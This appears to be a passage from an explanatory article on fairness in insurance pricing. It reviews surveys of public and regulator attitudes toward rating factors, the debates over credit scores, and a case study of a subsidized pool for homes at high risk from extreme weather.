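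Only two practices, pricing from a device that tracks how someone drives and pricing by the car's top speed, scored above the midpoint of 3. Respondents saw the least logic in using odd or even house numbers. Some Dutch car insurers have done something similar by charging more for house numbers that include a letter, such as 10A.

A life insurance discount for walking more than 10,000 steps a day also scored below the midpoint, although it rewards behavior as the car tracker does. Respondents felt they had little influence over it. The researchers suggest that some people cannot walk that far because of pain or a busy schedule, and that a step counter misses exercise such as weight training.

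Perceived logic explained 84% of the variation in fairness ratings, and perceived influence explained 54%. These figures come from comparing respondents with each other, so they show that people who saw more logic in the practices overall also thought them fairer. Respondents who tend to agree with any statement would add to that pattern, and calling a practice "logical" may be just another way of approving of it. So the result does not show that insurers could make their pricing seem fairer by explaining the factors they use. Puzzlingly, respondents rated top speed as fair but illogical, and the car's price as logical but unfair, unless the two were swapped by mistake in the paper.

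Two other questions bear on whether discrimination by proxy requires intent. In one, a burglary insurer charged more in areas with more burglaries, and as a side effect poorer people paid more. Respondents gave this an average fairness rating of 1.78. In the other, which was rated 1.99, a life insurer deliberately charged more in poor neighborhoods because poorer people die younger, and people with a migration background therefore paid more on average. The questions concern different products, but respondents did not excuse the burglary insurer even though the effect was unintended.

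A newer questionnaire directly addresses a conflict between fairness and accuracy. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), a fictional health insurer has employees assess applicants' risk of heart disease, then replaces the employees with AI. The AI favors brunettes. Its developer corrects this, but the corrected system charges some low-risk applicants too much. Hair color is a useful example because people are unlikely to have settled views about it, as they may about race or sex.

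### How the question changes the answer

A survey's overall result depends partly on which factors it asks about. The Insurance Research Council, which the insurance industry supports, found "overall positive attitudes" toward rating factors in a 2023 survey, according to Business Wire. About 85% of respondents thought it fair to price car insurance by past traffic violations. The council also asked about mileage, the condition of a home and the cost of rebuilding it. Kiviat asked about groceries and web browsing as well, and only three of the 16 car insurance factors scored above neutral on average. Both surveys found that people prefer factors closely connected to the insured risk.

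Kiviat thinks that telling people the data predicted claims probably made them more favorable. But the question didn't say who would pay more, and support for flood premiums fell when the owner was poor, which suggests that people care who pays more.

People may also react differently to a subsidy depending on whether a question mentions who receives it or who pays for it. *Triple-I Defends Risk-Based Pricing as Key to Affordable Insurance* (2025) quotes Sean Kevelighan, head of the Insurance Information Institute, warning that without risk-based pricing, lower-risk customers would subsidize riskier ones. More than half of the RAND respondents chose such a subsidy when it meant lower premiums for people in high-risk areas.

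According to Claims Journal, RAND also found that nearly 70% of respondents would want either the federal government or owners of low-risk homes to cover the increase if sea level rise made flood insurance more expensive in high-risk areas. This does not show that they would accept higher premiums themselves, because those who chose the government did not agree to pay more for insurance, and those without a flood policy would not pay for a subsidy between policyholders.

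Self-interest probably explains some of the differences between respondents. Dixon and Anderson found more support for risk-based pricing among men, older people, white people and those with higher incomes. People with higher incomes can more easily afford a high premium if they turn out to be high-risk. But self-interest does not explain everything, since men and older people generally pay more for life insurance when prices follow risk.

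People may also buy insurance they call unfair. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out that someone could condemn the step-counter discount in a survey and still choose the policy because it is cheaper. They also found that people disliked insurance sold only to certain groups, whether doctors or the unemployed, although doctors-only policies have long existed in the Netherlands.

The Dutch researchers do not think governments should ban everything that people dislike, citing taxes as unpopular but necessary. A legislature can use surveys to learn which rules voters are likely to resist, but surveys are less useful for choosing a particular premium. Even if nearly everyone wanted insurers to ignore group, a country driver in the pool of 1,000 could pay either 220 or 250, because neither the unaware nor the discrimination-free premium depends on that driver's group.

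### What regulators want insurers to test

Cavanaugh, Merkord and colleagues sent a survey to the insurance commissioner and one deputy in each of the 50 US states for *Regulatory Perspectives on Algorithmic Bias and Unfair Discrimination* (2024), and received ten replies. Most respondents agreed that insurers should check whether their models use data that act as proxies for protected groups. Most also wanted insurers to compare outcomes such as premiums across groups, and to give a rational explanation for all the data they use. The last of these goes beyond the US actuarial standard on risk classification, under which a correlation with costs is enough.

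Respondents disagreed about whether insurers should use race, recorded or estimated, to test for bias. Three opposed estimating it from names and addresses, and one of them cited the high error rate. This is a serious problem for regulators who want proxy tests, because those tests need some information about group membership. One respondent suggested asking customers to volunteer their race, but Cavanaugh and colleagues warn that some racial groups may be less willing to answer.

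Only four of the ten wanted insurers to compare loss ratios or other measures of profitability across groups. The choice of measure can determine which group seems disadvantaged, as it does under the unaware premium in the pool.

Most respondents were concerned about car insurers using credit scores, occupation, home ownership and criminal records unrelated to driving to set premiums. Most were not concerned about the use of driving records, age or marital status, and they were split over location, sex and education. People's control over these factors cannot explain this pattern, because nobody chooses their age. It is also not obvious why marital status should be more closely linked to accidents than home ownership.

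One respondent would allow any of these factors if claims data supported it. Another wanted legislatures to let regulators reject factors that are "destructive to the public good". These two would disagree even about a factor that everyone agreed was predictive.

Cavanaugh and colleagues argue that ten replies give a fair cross-section because state regulators often work together. Regulators who work together discuss the same proposals, but this does not show that those who did not reply hold the same views as those who did. Officials who care about algorithmic bias may also have been more likely to reply.

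### What policymakers asked about credit scores

Long before this survey, some US policymakers wanted to know why credit scores predict car insurance claims. For *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), Barbara Kiviat studied thousands of pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from debates about the use of these scores. Insurers argued that the scores were fair because they predicted claims. Kiviat found that policymakers judged the scores by whether people deserved to pay more, and asked what had given people low scores.

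According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, policymakers sought exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances" so that insurers would not penalize people whose scores had fallen after events such as the death of a spouse or child.

Claims data could show whether such an exception moves prices closer to expected losses. Suppose drivers with low scores cost an insurer 400 on average and other drivers cost 250. If recently widowed drivers with low scores cost 250, charging them 250 makes the price more accurate. If they cost 400 and are charged 250, other customers have to cover the difference of 150. People who think nobody should pay more because of a bereavement will support the exception in either case.

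The Society Pages also asks who will be protected if people object to algorithms only when they harm "good" people. An exception for bereavement does not help someone who drives well but whose score fell because of careless spending. It also requires customers to prove their misfortune to an insurer.

According to Kiviat, when statistical arguments failed to persuade policymakers, industry representatives repeatedly described credit scores as a sign of personal responsibility. This explanation appeals to the same idea that premiums should reflect what people deserve. It is plausible, but the Federal Trade Commission could not establish why the scores predict claims.

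### How one insurance pool combines solidarity and risk-based pricing

People who run insurance schemes have to turn ideas about fairness into prices. *That's Not Fair! Navigating the Duality of Fairness in Insurance* (Chalkias, Jarzabkowski and colleagues, 2025) is a four-year study of a national not-for-profit pool, called Fair Inc. in the paper, that covers homes at high risk of damage from extreme weather. The study draws on 69 interviews, 38 with people at Fair Inc. and 31 with insurers, brokers, officials and others who work with it.

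Before the pool existed, insurers priced these homes by risk. One interviewee at Fair Inc. had seen premiums of $35,000 to $50,000 a year for a $350,000 home, and called them "ludicrous" because nobody would pay them. An actuarially fair premium can be so high that nobody buys the insurance.

Insurers can now pass such policies to Fair Inc. for a fixed price that depends on the home's value but not its risk. A small levy on all home insurance policies helps pay the claims. One manager thought it was fine for their elderly mother to pay a little extra each year to help someone in another part of the country. Another said that eight out of ten people were saving at least half of their premium.

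The scheme still relies on accurate estimates of risk. One insurer explained that its algorithm compares a home's expected flood costs with Fair Inc.'s price. If the price is 600, the insurer passes a home with expected costs of 2,000 to Fair Inc. and keeps one with expected costs of 400. Which homes receive the subsidy therefore depends on risk models. This is the main evidence Chalkias and colleagues give for treating solidarity and actuarial fairness as dependent on each other.

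That evidence is convincing about how the scheme works, but it does not show that the two ideas of fairness are compatible. Somebody still pays the difference between 600 and 2,000. The levy falls on poor owners of safe homes, while some of the owners it helps may be well off.

The people interviewed also had their own interests. Insurers gain by transferring policies that would lose them money, and managers at Fair Inc. have reason to describe their work as a success. The researchers checked their conclusions with Fair Inc.'s executives, which helps catch factual errors but does not remove this bias. The researchers did not set out to survey the industry, and insurers without such a pool may think differently.

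The law that governs Fair Inc. also requires it to help the market return to risk-based pricing by a set date. Managers describe the goal as "affordable risk-reflective pricing". To reach it, Fair Inc. pays for repairs that make damaged homes more resilient and urges the government to spend more on disaster defenses. If these measures reduce expected losses enough, owners will be able to afford premiums that match their risk. If losses keep rising, the government will have to choose between extending the subsidy and letting some owners go without insurance.
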